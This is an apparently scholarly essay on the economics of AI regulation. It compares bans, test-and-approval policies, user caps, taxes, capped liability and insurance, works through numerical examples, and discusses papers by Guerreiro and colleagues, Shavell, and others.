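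The hardest assumption to meet is that the regulator knows ℓ*. The policy approves a single level and refuses all the others, so the regulator needs to know the benefits, risks and costs of systems that nobody has built. Developers usually know more about all of these. For example, the regulator might think that the ambitious design has a 50% chance of passing when the true chance is 95%. At 95%, the design is worth 18 to society before development, but a successful ban forces developers to build the one worth 15.

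Innovation also has no agreed unit. A regulator would have to base its ban on something it can check, such as the amount of computing used in training, and developers could then meet the limit with a system that is just as risky. The lack of a clear measure also makes reputation less effective at holding the regulator to its threat. When a regulator licenses a system it had said it would refuse, it may have broken its promise or learned that its first estimate was wrong. Developers can't easily tell which, and a regulator that wants to give in can always claim that its estimate was wrong.

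### Promises about testing

A regulator can also find it hard to keep promises about the tests. McClellan studies a regulator that, like the FDA, relies on a company to run and pay for trials. The company can stop at any time, and it may do so after poor early results while the regulator still wants more evidence.

The regulator's best plan starts with a fixed standard for approval. When the evidence becomes so weak that the company is about to quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the company going. It does so again each time the evidence reaches a new low, until the product looks so bad that the regulator lets the company stop. It never raises the standard, even if later results are better. McClellan sees something similar in the FDA's treatment of Alzheimer's drugs. After many failed trials, the agency proposed in 2018 to drop one of the criteria for success. However,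 that case involved many drugs, and the model has only one.

McClellan shows that the regulator doesn't have to break this promise, even when the results improve and the company has a reason to continue anyway. A version of the model without commitment has an equilibrium with the same outcome.

The result changes when the company knows more about its product than the regulator does, because the best plan can then include a fast track. Companies that say they are confident get a lower standard at first, but if their evidence falls below a fixed level, the standard jumps above where it started. The jump discourages companies with weaker products from pretending to be confident, since they are more likely to face it.

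By the time the standard is due to rise, however, the company has already chosen its track, and raising the standard then hurts the regulator as well as the company. The plan may also require the regulator to approve some products that it expects to do more harm than good, because companies need a reward for admitting that their products are weaker. McClellan concludes that the regulator can carry out this plan only if it can commit to it in advance.

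*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies applicants who can fake good results. The paper is mainly about employers but also mentions regulators auditing firms, and its model is easy to describe in those terms. An applicant is either good or bad, and only the applicant knows which. The regulator can license it, refuse it, or keep testing at a running cost. A bad applicant can pay to behave like a good one during the test, and if it does, the results are useless.

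The regulator therefore has to keep the test weak enough that faking isn't worth the cost. For a test that can only produce passes, this means

λ(H − V) ≤ c,

where λ is the rate at which good behaviour produces passes, H is what a licence is worth to the applicant, V is what a bad applicant expects if it carries on without faking, and c is the running cost of faking.

One plan is to keep such a test going forever and grant a licence only after a pass. Good applicants eventually pass, while bad ones wait forever, so V is 0 and the regulator can set λ at c/H. But the longer an applicant goes without passing, the more certain the regulator becomes that it is bad, and the less sense it makes to keep paying for the test. Without a binding commitment to continue, the regulator will refuse at some point. Bad applicants who expect this gain less from waiting, so V falls below 0 and faking becomes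 worthwhile.

A regulator that can't commit can lose the whole benefit of testing. Suppose licensing a good applicant is worth 1 to the regulator and licensing a bad one −1, and the two are equally likely. The applicant gains 1 from a licence and loses 1 from a refusal. Testing costs 0.25 per unit of time, faking costs 0.9, and both sides discount the future at a rate of 1. By Cetemen and Dilmé's formulas, a regulator with commitment can get about 0.05 from the endless test. Without commitment, the regulator doesn't test at all. It licenses or refuses immediately, and either choice has an expected value of 0.

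With these figures, testing without commitment is possible only if faking costs more than 1. The regulator then mostly looks for one kind of evidence at a time, either passes or failures, and weakens the test the longer it goes without a result. If it could commit, it would keep the test equally strong throughout.

Cetemen and Dilmé do assume one kind of commitment, that the regulator must grant the licence after a pass and refuse it after a failure. They suggest that an institution could impose this rule while leaving officials free to decide how to test and when to stop. If officials could ignore the results, some outcomes would stay the same, but in other cases the regulator would choose its tests partly at random and bad applicants would sometimes fake.

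### When many developers take the same risk

In the two-design example, one developer is enough to make the regulator give in, but sometimes it takes several. Suppose three developers face the same choice, and the regulator must spend 50 on a laboratory before it can test any ambitious system. If only one developer builds an ambitious system, testing it is worth 20, less than the laboratory costs. Releasing it untested would be a loss on average, so the regulator refuses approval. If all three build one, testing them is worth 60, so the regulator pays for the laboratory.

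A developer that expects the others to build modest systems should therefore do the same, since it would earn 25 instead of losing 20. If it expects them to build ambitious systems, it should do so too and earn 30. Either outcome can last, but society gains 45 if the developers all build modest systems and loses 50 if they all build ambitious ones.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, find this pattern in banking. Banks can invest more if they rely on short-term debt and keep little cash in reserve, but then they need new funding in a crisis. The central bank can rescue them by cutting interest rates. This affects the whole economy, and part of the damage is the same however many banks need help. A rescue therefore isn't worth the damage when few banks are in trouble, but the central bank has little choice when most of them are.

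So a bank that expects a rescue wants to take the same risks as other banks, because the central bank will step in when they fail together. Under some conditions, banks may either expect no help and hold enough cash to do without it, or hold no cash and get a full rescue. Breaking large banks into smaller ones makes no difference in the basic model, because the smaller banks can still all take the same risk.

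The comparison with AI is limited because an interest rate cut helps every bank that borrows, while a regulator can license one system and refuse another. Developers gain safety in numbers only if giving in has a fixed cost, such as the laboratory, that does not grow with the number of systems approved. Lost reputation could be another such cost. Farhi and Tirole cite a model by Chari and Kehoe in which a government that rescues firms once is expected to do so again, and they note that this loss of reputation also works like a fixed cost. A regulator worried about its reputation might then refuse a single ambitious system but give in when several arrive at once.

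## Why approval without commitment can fall short of efficiency

A regulator that can't keep a threat to ban certain designs can still follow its ordinary rules for testing and approval. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues study this sequential policy in four steps:

1. The developer chooses an innovation level and pays for development.
2. The regulator looks at the finished system and either allows immediate release or requires a test.
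3. The test results arrive, and everyone revises their estimate of the harm.
4. The regulator approves the system for the long run or refuses it.

For any system it receives at step 2, the regulator makes the same testing and release decisions as the first-best planner would. Any inefficiency comes from step 1, where the developer chooses what to build, knowing how the regulator will respond.

### What the developer leaves out

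Let R(ℓ) be the remaining harm that one person can expect from a system of level ℓ, calculated before the test. It includes harm only if the regulator approves the system, because a refused system does no long-run harm. If a system has a 50% chance of passing and would then cause 60 units of harm, R(ℓ) is 30.

Let U(ℓ) be what users can expect to gain from the system, again counting only the cases where it passes. If the system needs a test, and the test is very small, society's expected gain is

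W(ℓ) = β[U(ℓ) − (N + 1)R(ℓ)] − f(ℓ),

where β is the weight of the long run and f(ℓ) is the development cost. The developer collects U(ℓ) from its users and suffers only one share of the harm, so its expected profit is

V(ℓ) = β[U(ℓ) − R(ℓ)] − f(ℓ).

The two differ by βNR(ℓ), the remaining harm to everyone except the developer. If this harm increases with the level, the developer has more reason than society to choose a high level.

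Proposition 2 of the September 2024 version formalizes this. It assumes that the regulator follows the sequential policy, and that both the first-best system and the one the developer chooses under regulation are risky enough to need a test. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, the only other condition needed is that R(ℓ) rises with ℓ. The developer then chooses a higher innovation level than the first-best level.

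The proof compares two systems that both need a test. Suppose the planner likes the more innovative one at least as much as the other, even after counting N + 1 shares of its extra remaining harm. The developer counts only one share, so it must strictly prefer the more innovative system. The developer therefore can't choose a level of innovation below the planner's favourite, because it would prefer the planner's favourite.

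This shows only that the developer's level is at least as high as the first-best. If the developer can vary the level smoothly, it will usually choose a higher one. A tiny increase from the first-best level makes almost no difference to society overall, but the developer gains because other people bear nearly all the extra harm.

The condition on R(ℓ) is an assumption about AI systems that the rest of the model doesn't guarantee. A more innovative system is more useful, so the regulator will accept more harm from it. But its harm is also more uncertain, so it may fail the test more often, and failed systems add nothing to R(ℓ). Remaining harm can therefore rise or fall with innovation.

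When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risks, Guerreiro and colleagues add two conditions. As the level rises, the developer's estimate of remaining harm must not rise faster than the regulator's, and its estimate of the revenue from approved systems must rise at least as fast. General optimism isn't enough, because a developer that was overconfident about familiar systems but realistic about new ones might stick to the familiar ones.

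### Where the loss comes from

In the earlier example with two designs, the ambitious system has a 50% chance of passing its test and would then do 60 of harm, none of which falls on the developer. In millions of dollars, the outcomes under the sequential policy are:

| | Modest system | Ambitious system |
|---|---|---|
| Society's expected gain | 15 | 0 |
| Expected remaining harm | 10 | 30 |
| Developer's expected profit | 25 | 30 |

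In each column, the developer's profit is society's gain plus the remaining harm, which the developer can ignore. With the ambitious system, society's gain is 15 lower but the remaining harm is 20 higher, so the developer earns 5 more and prefers that system.

Society can even end up worse off than if nobody had built anything. If the ambitious system cost 24 to develop, the developer would still choose it, for a profit of 26, and society's result would be −4. If it cost 26, the profit would fall to 24 and the developer would build the modest system. The ambitious system would still leave more harm, but the difference would no longer be enough to change the developer's choice.

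If an ambitious system that passes its test did no harm, and the original example were otherwise unchanged, the developer's profit would still be 30, but society's expected gain would now be ½ × 100 − 20 = 30 too. Both would prefer the ambitious system, so the loss would disappear even though the regulator still could not bind itself in advance.

When the ambitious system leaves no remaining harm, the developer values it exactly as society does, whether or not it is the better choice. This does not depend on our having made the ambitious system more attractive to society. If we also raise its development cost to 40, it brings society and the developer only 10 each. Both then prefer the modest system, which brings society 15 and the developer 25.

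The loss can disappear even if some harm remains. If the ambitious system did h of harm after passing, society's expected gain from it would be 30 − h/2. The developer's choice is efficient when h is 30 or less. Above that, the loss is h/2 − 15, or 15 when h is 60.

A numerical example in the January 2024 version supports the same explanation. In that example, Guerreiro and colleagues note that a developer forced to test its system would choose the same innovation level as the planner. Both would release the system only if the test showed no external harm, so the developer would have no external harm to ignore.

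This makes the loss easier to predict for some risks than others. If the danger is a specific flaw that a test will either find or rule out, an approved system may cause little harm. But a regulator may approve a system that it knows will make political polarization somewhat worse. Developers then have a reason to aim for systems that are just good enough to pass.

### How far the developer overshoots

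Proposition 2 gives the direction of the error but not its size, which an example can illustrate. A developer can choose any level ℓ. A system of level ℓ is worth 200ℓ^(3/4) to users and costs 10ℓ² to develop. Its harm is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 500ℓ, and a quick, free test reveals the amount. The developer again bears none of the harm.

| | First-best | Developer's choice |
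|---|---|---|
| Innovation level | 1 | 1.59 |
| Chance of passing the test | 40% | 36% |
| Developer's expected profit | 70 | 75.6 |
| Society's expected gain | 30 | 25.2 |

The developer goes 59% further than it should, and society loses 16% of what it could have gained. The developer accepts a lower chance of approval because the system will be worth more if it passes. The regulator is still useful because it refuses nearly two thirds of the systems at the developer's chosen level. Other assumptions would give different percentages, so the 16% is not a forecast for AI.

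### When developers are too cautious

If remaining harm is the same at every level of innovation, it doesn't affect which level the developer chooses, and approval without commitment is efficient. If remaining harm falls as innovation rises, the developer may innovate too little.

For example, suppose an old design costs 15 to build, is worth 40 and does 30 of known harm. A new design costs 20, is worth 100 and has a 40% chance of passing a test, in which case it would do no harm. Society expects to gain 20 from the new design and lose 5 from the old one. The developer earns 20 on average from the new design and 25 from the old one, so it builds the old one. Once the old design is built, the regulator approves it because its value of 40 exceeds its harm of 30.

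Tests can also discourage innovation by delaying sales, which is why Proposition 2 requires both systems to need a test. Suppose two systems cost the same to develop. The first is worth 100 and causes 60 in harm, so the regulator releases it immediately. The second is worth 260 and causes either 130 or 450 in harm, with equal probability, so it needs a test, which takes up 30% of its useful life.

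Society gains 40 from the first system and 0.7 × ½ × 130 = 45.5 from the second. The developer earns 100 from the first and 0.7 × ½ × 260 = 91 from the second. So it builds the first, although society would prefer the second, more innovative one. Expected remaining harm rises with innovation here, from 60 to 65 before we account for the delay. The developer innovates too little because it wants to avoid the test.

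In January 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues stated their result without the condition that both systems need a test. Their proof gave the two systems the same number of early users, although one might be on general sale while the other was still in testing. The September 2024 version fixed this by adding the condition.

A delay can also help. In the example with the modest and ambitious designs, a test that took up more than a tenth of the ambitious system's life would reduce the developer's expected profit from it below 25. The developer would then build the modest system even without a ban. But once the ambitious system existed, a regulator that could run the test faster would want to do so, so a threat of slow testing has the same weakness as a threat of refusal.

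### When users keep part of the value

The model also assumes that the developer is a monopolist and can charge users everything the system is worth to them. Real developers face competitors, and many offer free versions, so users keep part of the value. The developer ignores that part, just as it ignores harm to other people. Its profit therefore equals society's gain, plus the remaining harm to others, minus the value that users keep.

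In the two-design example, the outcome depends on the developer's share of the value:

| Developer's share of the value | What it builds | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 37.5% | Nothing | 0 |
| 37.5% to 50% | Modest system | 15 |
| Above 50% | Ambitious system | 0 |

In the middle range, the two errors cancel out and the developer makes the right choice. Below that range, the developer can't recover even the modest system's development cost, so nobody builds anything and society loses 15. A regulator that considered only the risk of excessive innovation would miss this loss.

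I think this is the model's most questionable assumption, and its effect is easy to underestimate.

### Why the first-best can be more innovative than the market

Proposition 2 compares the first-best with what a developer builds under regulation. Without regulation, the developer may choose a less risky design than the planner would. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that the planner can be careful either by choosing a safer design or by testing a risky one and withdrawing it if the results are bad. A planner that tests and withdraws can choose a riskier design.

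The paper's appendix gives a numerical example but omits the number of households, which affects the answer. The planner's level of 10.7 is consistent with 10,000 households, but with that many the planner would do slightly better by choosing level 0.04 and releasing the system immediately. That would raise the welfare gain from 1,717 to 1,767. The example works only with more than about 10,600 households.

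One example has 12,000 households. A system is worth √ℓ to each user and costs 5ℓ² to develop. It has a 10% chance of causing no external harm. Otherwise, each user causes about 1.016ℓ⁴ of harm to every person, including the developer. A tiny test reveals whether the system is harmful, and the long run has a weight of 0.7.

| | Innovation level | Release | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
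| Developer without regulation | 0.57 | Immediate | −13.5 million |
| First-best | 12.1 | Only if the test shows no harm | 2,190 |
| Developer under the sequential policy | 0.07 | Immediate | 313 |

The unregulated developer releases its system without testing it and bears a share of any harm. That share rises steeply with ℓ, so the developer chooses ℓ = 0.57. The planner accepts a 90% chance of wasting the development cost because it will never release a harmful system.

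This comparison depends on the developer being harmed by its own product. If it were not harmed, it would choose a level of about 71 without regulation, far above the first-best level.

The last row isn't in the paper, but follows from the same numbers. Under the sequential policy, the developer earns about 3,129 by building a system just safe enough for permanent approval without a test, compared with 2,190 on average if it aimed for the planner's level. It therefore innovates too little, and harm cancels nine tenths of the value of what it sells. Proposition 2 doesn't apply, because the developer avoids the test and the planner's system has no remaining harm. With 26,000 households or more, the tested system becomes more profitable, and the developer chooses exactly the planner's level.

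### How the result changed between versions

The verdict on testing and approval depends on which version of the paper one reads:

| Version | Who chooses the innovation level | Verdict on testing and approval |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 and January 2024 | The developer | Not enough, because developers still take too much risk |
| September 2024 | The developer | Second-best |
| March 2025 and May 2026 | Nobody, because the system already exists | First-best |

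In November 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues recommended combining mandatory tests with liability for harm. In a simpler case they considered, where nobody can test a system before an irreversible release, capping innovation at the level the planner would choose achieves the first-best. But the regulator must be able to commit to this cap, for the same reason that it must be able to commit to the ban on every level except ℓ*.

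By September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues had concluded that the necessary taxes on harm were impractical, and they recommended testing and approval even though it distorts the developer's choice of design. In March 2025, they removed that choice from the model, so the developer now starts with a system it has already designed. One proposition still describes the developer's "innovation" decisions as efficient under certain taxes, although the developer no longer makes any such decisions.

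In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a regulator can achieve the first-best without commitment by following the ordinary rules and capping the number of users in a test, even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes about the risks. This is Proposition 6, the main result of the newer versions.

The proof relies on every developer wanting at least as many users as the planner does. This holds because developers ignore most of the harm to others and are, by assumption, no more pessimistic than society. If the planner wants a test with 10,000 users, the regulator can limit every developer to 10,000 licences without asking what they think. A developer that expects no harm and one that shares the regulator's fears will both sell exactly that many.

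The assumption about pessimism isn't very demanding. Where the regulator wants full release, a developer that suffers like any household would hold back only if it expected at least N + 1 times as much external harm as the regulator does. More importantly, "first-best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs, so the policy will be too cautious if the developer's optimism is correct.

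Proposition 6 is consistent with Proposition 2. Once the ambitious system in the two-design example exists, testing it is worth 20 to society, and no planner could do better with that system. The loss of 15 appears only if we start from the point where the developer could still have built the modest one. The regulator follows the same kind of policy in both cases, but the planner in the newer versions can't choose a different design.

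The newer result therefore fits systems that developers had already finished when the regulator introduced its rules. Developers of later systems can consider the rules when deciding what to build, so the September 2024 result becomes relevant. An exception would be a developer that competition forces to build the ambitious system whatever it expects from the regulator. By Kydland and Prescott's reasoning, a promise to refuse that system would then be useless even if the regulator could keep it. Society would still lose 15 compared with the modest design, and only control over development could prevent the loss.

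## Whether taxes and liability can correct the developer's choice

Under approval regulation, a developer may build the wrong system because other people bear the harm that remains after approval. The usual economic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the external harm an activity causes. The tax can be ex ante, charged on release for the harm the regulator expects, or ex post, charged for the harm that actually happens. Full legal liability affects the developer's decisions the same way as an ex-post tax, but the money goes to the victims.

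In the earlier example of the modest and ambitious designs, suppose the regulator still tests and approves systems but also charges a release fee equal to the remaining harm. With all figures in millions of dollars, the fee is 10 for the modest system and 60 for an ambitious system that has passed its test. The developer earns 40 − 10 − 15 = 15 from the modest design and ½ × (100 − 60) − 20 = 0 from the ambitious one, so it builds the modest system without any threat of a ban. Society gains the same amounts, so the modest system is also the better choice for society.

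The table compares this fee with having no charge and with two cases in which a charge fails.

| Developer's expected profit | Modest system | Ambitious system |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25 | 30 |
| Fee equal to remaining harm | 15 | 0 |
| Liability capped at 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Full fee, developer 90% sure of passing the test | 15 | 16 |

### Why a fee is easier to keep than a ban

Refusing an ambitious system that has passed its test wastes 40. Charging the developer 60 for it wastes nothing, because the developer still keeps 40 and so releases the system. The regulator can therefore carry out its threat to charge without hurting anyone but the developer.

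The regulator has no strong reason to collect the money. In the model built by Guerreiro and colleagues, a dollar is worth the same whoever holds it, so any tax that still allows a good system's release is as good as any other. In Proposition 5 of their May 2026 version, the regulator sets this tax to zero. That does no damage in their model, where the system already exists. But a developer that expected a zero tax while choosing a design would go back to the ambitious one.

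The regulator also needs to know less to set the fee than to impose the ban. Banning every level except ℓ* requires comparing systems that nobody has built, while setting the fee only requires estimating the harm from a finished system, which the regulator must do anyway to decide on approval. The estimate can be fairly rough. If the regulator gets the modest system's fee right, any fee between 30 and 100 on the ambitious one leads the developer to choose the modest design and still allows an ambitious system that has passed to go on sale. The approval decision alone allows more error, since any estimate below 100 gives the right decision.

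Putting a price on a more polarized electorate is still hard. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey possible AI taxes and count measurement among the main difficulties. One option they consider is a consumption tax on AI services, which is much easier to calculate but isn't tied to harm. In the example, a tax on revenue would lead the developer to choose the modest design only if the rate were between 50% and 62.5%. A lower rate would leave the ambitious design more profitable, and a higher one would make both designs unprofitable. Faivre and Cen also point out that taxes can pay for regulators, and even a badly targeted tax would do that.

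Charging a developer for all the harm its system causes can stop it from building a worthwhile system when users keep part of the value. With no fee, a developer that collects only 45% of the value builds the modest system and earns a profit of 3. With the full fee it would lose 7, so it builds nothing and society forgoes a net gain of 15. The developer must collect at least 62.5% of the value to avoid a loss on the modest system under the full fee.

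### When the developer cannot pay

Proposition 3 of the May 2026 version covers ex-post taxes when the developer and society have the same beliefs. The developer's payoff is then social welfare minus household income, which the developer can't affect, so it tests and releases exactly as the planner would. In the September 2024 version, where the developer also chooses the innovation level, Guerreiro and colleagues find that full liability corrects that choice too. In the example, a developer that had to pay for 200 of harm would withdraw a system worth 100 even without a regulator.

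In practice, liability is limited. If the developer in the example never pays more than 20, it earns ½ × (100 − 20) − 20 = 20 from the ambitious design. The modest design causes only 10 of harm, which is below the cap, so it still earns the developer 15. With any cap below 30, the developer chooses the ambitious design.

A company's assets limit how much it can pay in damages, and the law can limit its liability further. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to protect participating developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. One variant would protect them only in smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then remain liable for the largest harms, which are the ones they are least likely to be able to pay for.

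Even a high cap on liability can remove most of the deterrent if the harm is unlikely but very large. Suppose the remaining harm of 60 is a one-in-ten chance of 600, and the developer can pay no more than its revenue of 100. It then expects to pay 10. The ambitious design earns it ½ × (100 − 10) − 20 = 25, which is more than the 15 from the modest design. In general, a developer with capped liability overvalues a release by the expected damage above the cap, here 0.1 × 500 = 50.

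An upfront fee solves this problem, because the developer can pay 60 out of its revenue of 100. If the expected harm were more than 100, the developer couldn't pay the full fee, but in that case the regulator wouldn't want a release either. The disadvantage is that the developer usually pays for a disaster that never happens.

The upfront tax works less well during a test. In the earlier example, the system brings each user 100 and has only a 10% chance of low harm, so each test user causes 202 of harm on average. The best test had about 47,000 users, although a conclusive one needed 100,000. If the tax can't exceed revenue, the developer pays only 100 for each test user and collects 100 from that user. The test costs the developer nothing, so it uses at least 100,000 people. Proposition 7 of the May 2026 version states the general result. The problem doesn't arise in the September 2024 version,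 because even a tiny test is enough there.

Insurance is a private form of upfront charge. A developer that must insure against the one-in-ten disaster would pay a premium of at least 60 and would no longer gain from its inability to pay. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this could reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but probably not without government intervention. He suggests requiring a few major developers to insure through a specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and not letting a company set up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea. One difficulty is that the insurer must have the 600 when the disaster happens. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

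### When the developer expects less harm

Under full ex-post liability, a developer still decides according to the damages it expects to pay. If it expects less harm than the regulator does, it overvalues each user by

(N + χ)(Eₛ − E_d),

where Eₛ and E_d are the external harm that the regulator and the developer expect from one user to one person, and χ is again 1 if the developer suffers too and 0 if it doesn't.

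Suppose there are 999 households, χ is 1 and the system is worth 100 to each user. The regulator expects each user to do 0.2 of harm to each person, or 200 in total per user. The developer expects 0.05 per person, or 50 in total. The developer therefore expects a net gain of 50 per user, while the regulator expects a net loss of 100, and the developer releases the system even though it will have to pay for all the damage.

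An ex-ante tax uses the regulator's estimate, so it removes nearly all of this gap. The developer would pay 999 × 0.2 = 199.8 per user and would keep the system off the market. The only part left is the developer's optimism about its own share of the harm. In Proposition 4 of the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues correct for this by adding χ(Eₛ − E_d) to the tax. The regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs, but it hardly needs to in this example because the addition is only 0.15, less than a thousandth of the tax.

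Optimism about the test is more serious. Suppose the developer of the ambitious design accepts that a system that passes will do 60 of harm, but thinks its system has a 90% chance of passing where the regulator thinks 50%. Even though it will pay the full fee if the system passes, it still expects 0.9 × 40 − 20 = 16 from the ambitious design, compared with 15 from the modest one. The fee is correct and the developer can afford it, but it falls due only after the developer has chosen its design.

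To correct this, the regulator would have to charge for the optimism itself. In the May 2026 version, the tax in the first period includes the term

[β/(1 − β)] × q × N × (G_d − Gₛ).

Here q is the chance that the test gives an answer, and G_d and Gₛ are what the developer and the regulator expect society to gain per user from a decision based on that answer. The taxes in the September 2024 version did not include this term. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledged there that their taxes corrected the release decisions but not the innovation level.

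Applying the same idea to the choice of design means charging the developer extra for starting the ambitious project. The developer expects the finished system to be worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 after the fee, while the regulator expects it to be worth 0.5 × 40 = 20. A charge of 16 equals the difference and reduces the developer's expected profit to 0.

But the regulator has to ask the developer what it believes, and a developer can always gain by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. If it answers "50%", the charge disappears and the developer expects 16 again. If it answers "25%", the formula gives a charge of −10, so the regulator pays the developer 10 to start a project the regulator wants to prevent.

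The regulator could instead set a fee high enough to deter the ambitious design whatever the developer believes about its chance of passing. If the developer had to pay 66 when an ambitious system was approved, it would earn only 100 − 66 − 20 = 14 even if it were certain of passing. But the regulator would have to know that the modest design is better, which it would also need to know for a ban.

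### One tax or one limit

Since the regulator can't observe beliefs, Guerreiro and colleagues compare two policies that don't depend on them. One is a linear tax, which charges the same amount for every user. The other is Proposition 6's limit on the number of users, which achieves the first-best outcome for a system that already exists.

After the test, a tax works as well as the power to approve or refuse release. The regulator sets the tax to zero if the system should be released and to the full price if it should not. A tax equal to the full price leaves the developer with nothing to gain from selling, so it has the same effect as a refusal.

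The difference appears in the size of the test. Consider again the system whose best test has 47,000 users, with χ = 0 and α = ½. One kind of developer agrees with the regulator that the chance of a good result is 10%, while another thinks it is 20%. The regulator can't tell which kind it faces and considers them equally likely.

| Policy | Test size if the developer thinks 10% | Test size if the developer thinks 20% | Average value per household |
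|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear tax, about 383 per test user | 17,000 | 68,000 | 1.30 |
| Limit of 47,000 users | 47,000 | 47,000 | 1.44 |

With the tax, the developer accepts a loss of 283 on each test user for the chance to sell to everyone later. The more optimistic developer values that chance twice as highly and runs a test four times as large. A tax of 270 would lead the developer that agrees with the regulator to choose the right test size, but the more optimistic one would then test on all 100,000 users. In Proposition 5, Guerreiro and colleagues derive the tax that balances these mistakes on average. The limit avoids these mistakes because both developers want a test larger than 47,000 users.

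Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish this from Martin Weitzman's argument for limiting quantities. In Weitzman's analysis, firms know their own costs better than the regulator does, and limits work better than taxes when a small error in the tax would cause a large change in output. Here the regulator may know everything about the system and still set the wrong tax, because it doesn't know how the developer will respond.

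A nonlinear tax can reproduce the limit. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues construct one that is zero if the developer chooses the efficient number of users and otherwise takes all the revenue from the test and all the later profit the developer expects the test to bring. The regulator can't see that expectation, but a penalty large enough to deter the most optimistic developer would deter the others too. A large enough subsidy for choosing the efficient number would also work. Both schemes amount to a limit, because the regulator has to work out the efficient number first and could simply make it the limit.

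### Testing and liability together

Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful about liability. They found that capped liability alone left developers taking too much risk, but that combining it with mandatory testing came much closer to the socially optimal outcome.

The model in the paper's December 2023 version limits liability to the developer's revenue and assumes that a test fully reveals the harm. If the ambitious system passes its test, the developer knows it will have to pay 60, which is below the limit of 100, so it pays for all the harm. If the test shows harm of 200, the developer would owe all its revenue and gain nothing from release. Its expected profits are again 15 from the modest system and 0 from the ambitious one, so it builds the modest one, and the regulator doesn't have to approve anything.

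Testing has to be mandatory because the developer may not choose it. If the ambitious system turns out badly, the developer ends up with no revenue whether it tested and withdrew the system or released it untested. It therefore gains nothing by testing, and any delay would be a reason to skip the test. But if the developer releases a bad system untested, society suffers harm of 200.

The combination isn't quite efficient, because some systems should go on sale immediately. For the earlier system that does either 40 or 90 of harm per user, a mandatory test that takes up 30% of its useful life lowers its value per household from 35 to 24.5, but one that takes up 2% lowers it only to 34.3. This is what Guerreiro and colleagues mean when they write that the policy "comes close" to the optimum if testing takes up little of a system's useful life. In the abstract of another 2023 version, they go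 further and write that the policy "implements" the optimum.

The December 2023 paper shows that if the regulator exempts safer systems from testing, their developers choose the wrong innovation level. The developer of an exempt system doesn't know the harm when it releases the system, so the cap on liability protects it again. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Rebelo would let the regulator exempt systems that are very close to existing ones. He compares testing every trivial change to running a new clinical trial because an aspirin has changed colour. If the exemption covers only minor changes, the developer's choice may not be distorted much.

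The assumption that tests reveal everything matters more. If a system that passes still has a one-in-ten chance of doing 600 of harm, the developer again expects to pay only 10 and prefers the ambitious design. By September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues had added this remaining uncertainty to their model, along with developers who disagree with the regulator. They concluded that liability leaves too much risk because it is capped and developers are optimistic, and they replaced it with approval.

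Liability can still be useful alongside approval. Adding liability capped at 20 to approval lowers the developer's profit from 30 to 20 on the ambitious design and from 25 to 15 on the modest one. The ambitious design is still more profitable by 5, so the developer's choice doesn't change in this example. A cap of 35 would make the modest design more profitable, and approval would still stop systems that fail.

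### Whose beliefs count

The argument against liability depends on developers being more optimistic than society. Guerreiro and colleagues support this assumption with public statements by well-known researchers, which are fairly weak evidence. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has dismissed fears about AI as overblown, but so has Richard Sutton, a university professor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expects serious problems with cybersecurity and biology and still thinks the right response is "to ship product and learn".

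A better argument relies on the winner's curse, a selection effect that Trout lists alongside overconfident founders among the distortions in the frontier AI industry. When several people estimate the same uncertain value, the one who acts is often the one who overestimated it most. Under the full fee, a developer builds the ambitious design only if it estimates the chance of passing at above 87.5%. If the true chance is 50% and many developers make honest but imprecise estimates, those who go ahead will all be too optimistic, even if the industry's estimates are right on average.

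Developers can also be too pessimistic. If the ambitious design has a 95% chance of passing but its developer thinks 80%, the developer expects only 12 under the full fee and builds the modest system. Society then gets 15 when it could have had 18. To correct this, the tax would have to be lower than the actual harm.

Another assumption is that the regulator's beliefs are the right measure of welfare. In the model, the disagreement is "dogmatic", meaning that neither side treats the other's opinion as evidence. A sensible regulator would at least ask why the developer is so confident. Suppose it gives probability w to the developer being right that the chance of passing is 90%, and probability 1 − w to the chance being 50%. The ambitious design is then worth 16w to society, which exceeds the modest design's 15 only if w is above about 94%. Below that, the regulator should prefer the modest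 design even if it thinks the developer is probably right. It would have more reason to defer if the ambitious design offered a larger advantage.

### When developers know more

If the developer's confidence comes from knowledge, charging for harm works better than a ban. Suppose the ambitious design has a 95% chance of passing, and only the developer knows this. Under the full fee, the developer expects 18 from the ambitious design and 15 from the modest one, so it correctly chooses the ambitious one. A regulator that still put the chance at 50% would have banned that design. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce the damages.

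Shavell made this the main argument for liability in his model of liability and regulation. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies. The regulator therefore sets the same safety standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each company adjust to its own risk, but a company responds only to

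(chance that victims sue) × (the smaller of the harm and its assets).

A company that could cause $280 million of harm, but has only $150 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, will act as if the harm were $75 million.

Governments can change the first part of this expression more easily than the second. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes European proposals that would shift some of the burden of proof from victims to developers, for example by presuming that a system is defective unless the developer shows otherwise. Even if this made a lawsuit certain to succeed, the company could lose only its $150 million in assets, so it would still ignore the other $130 million of harm.

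Shavell finds that when liability is not too weak, the regulator should set a lower standard than it would without liability. The standard then mainly restrains companies that liability doesn't, while more dangerous companies take extra care because they might have to pay damages. If liability is very weak, no company does more than the standard requires, so the regulator should set the same standard as it would without liability.

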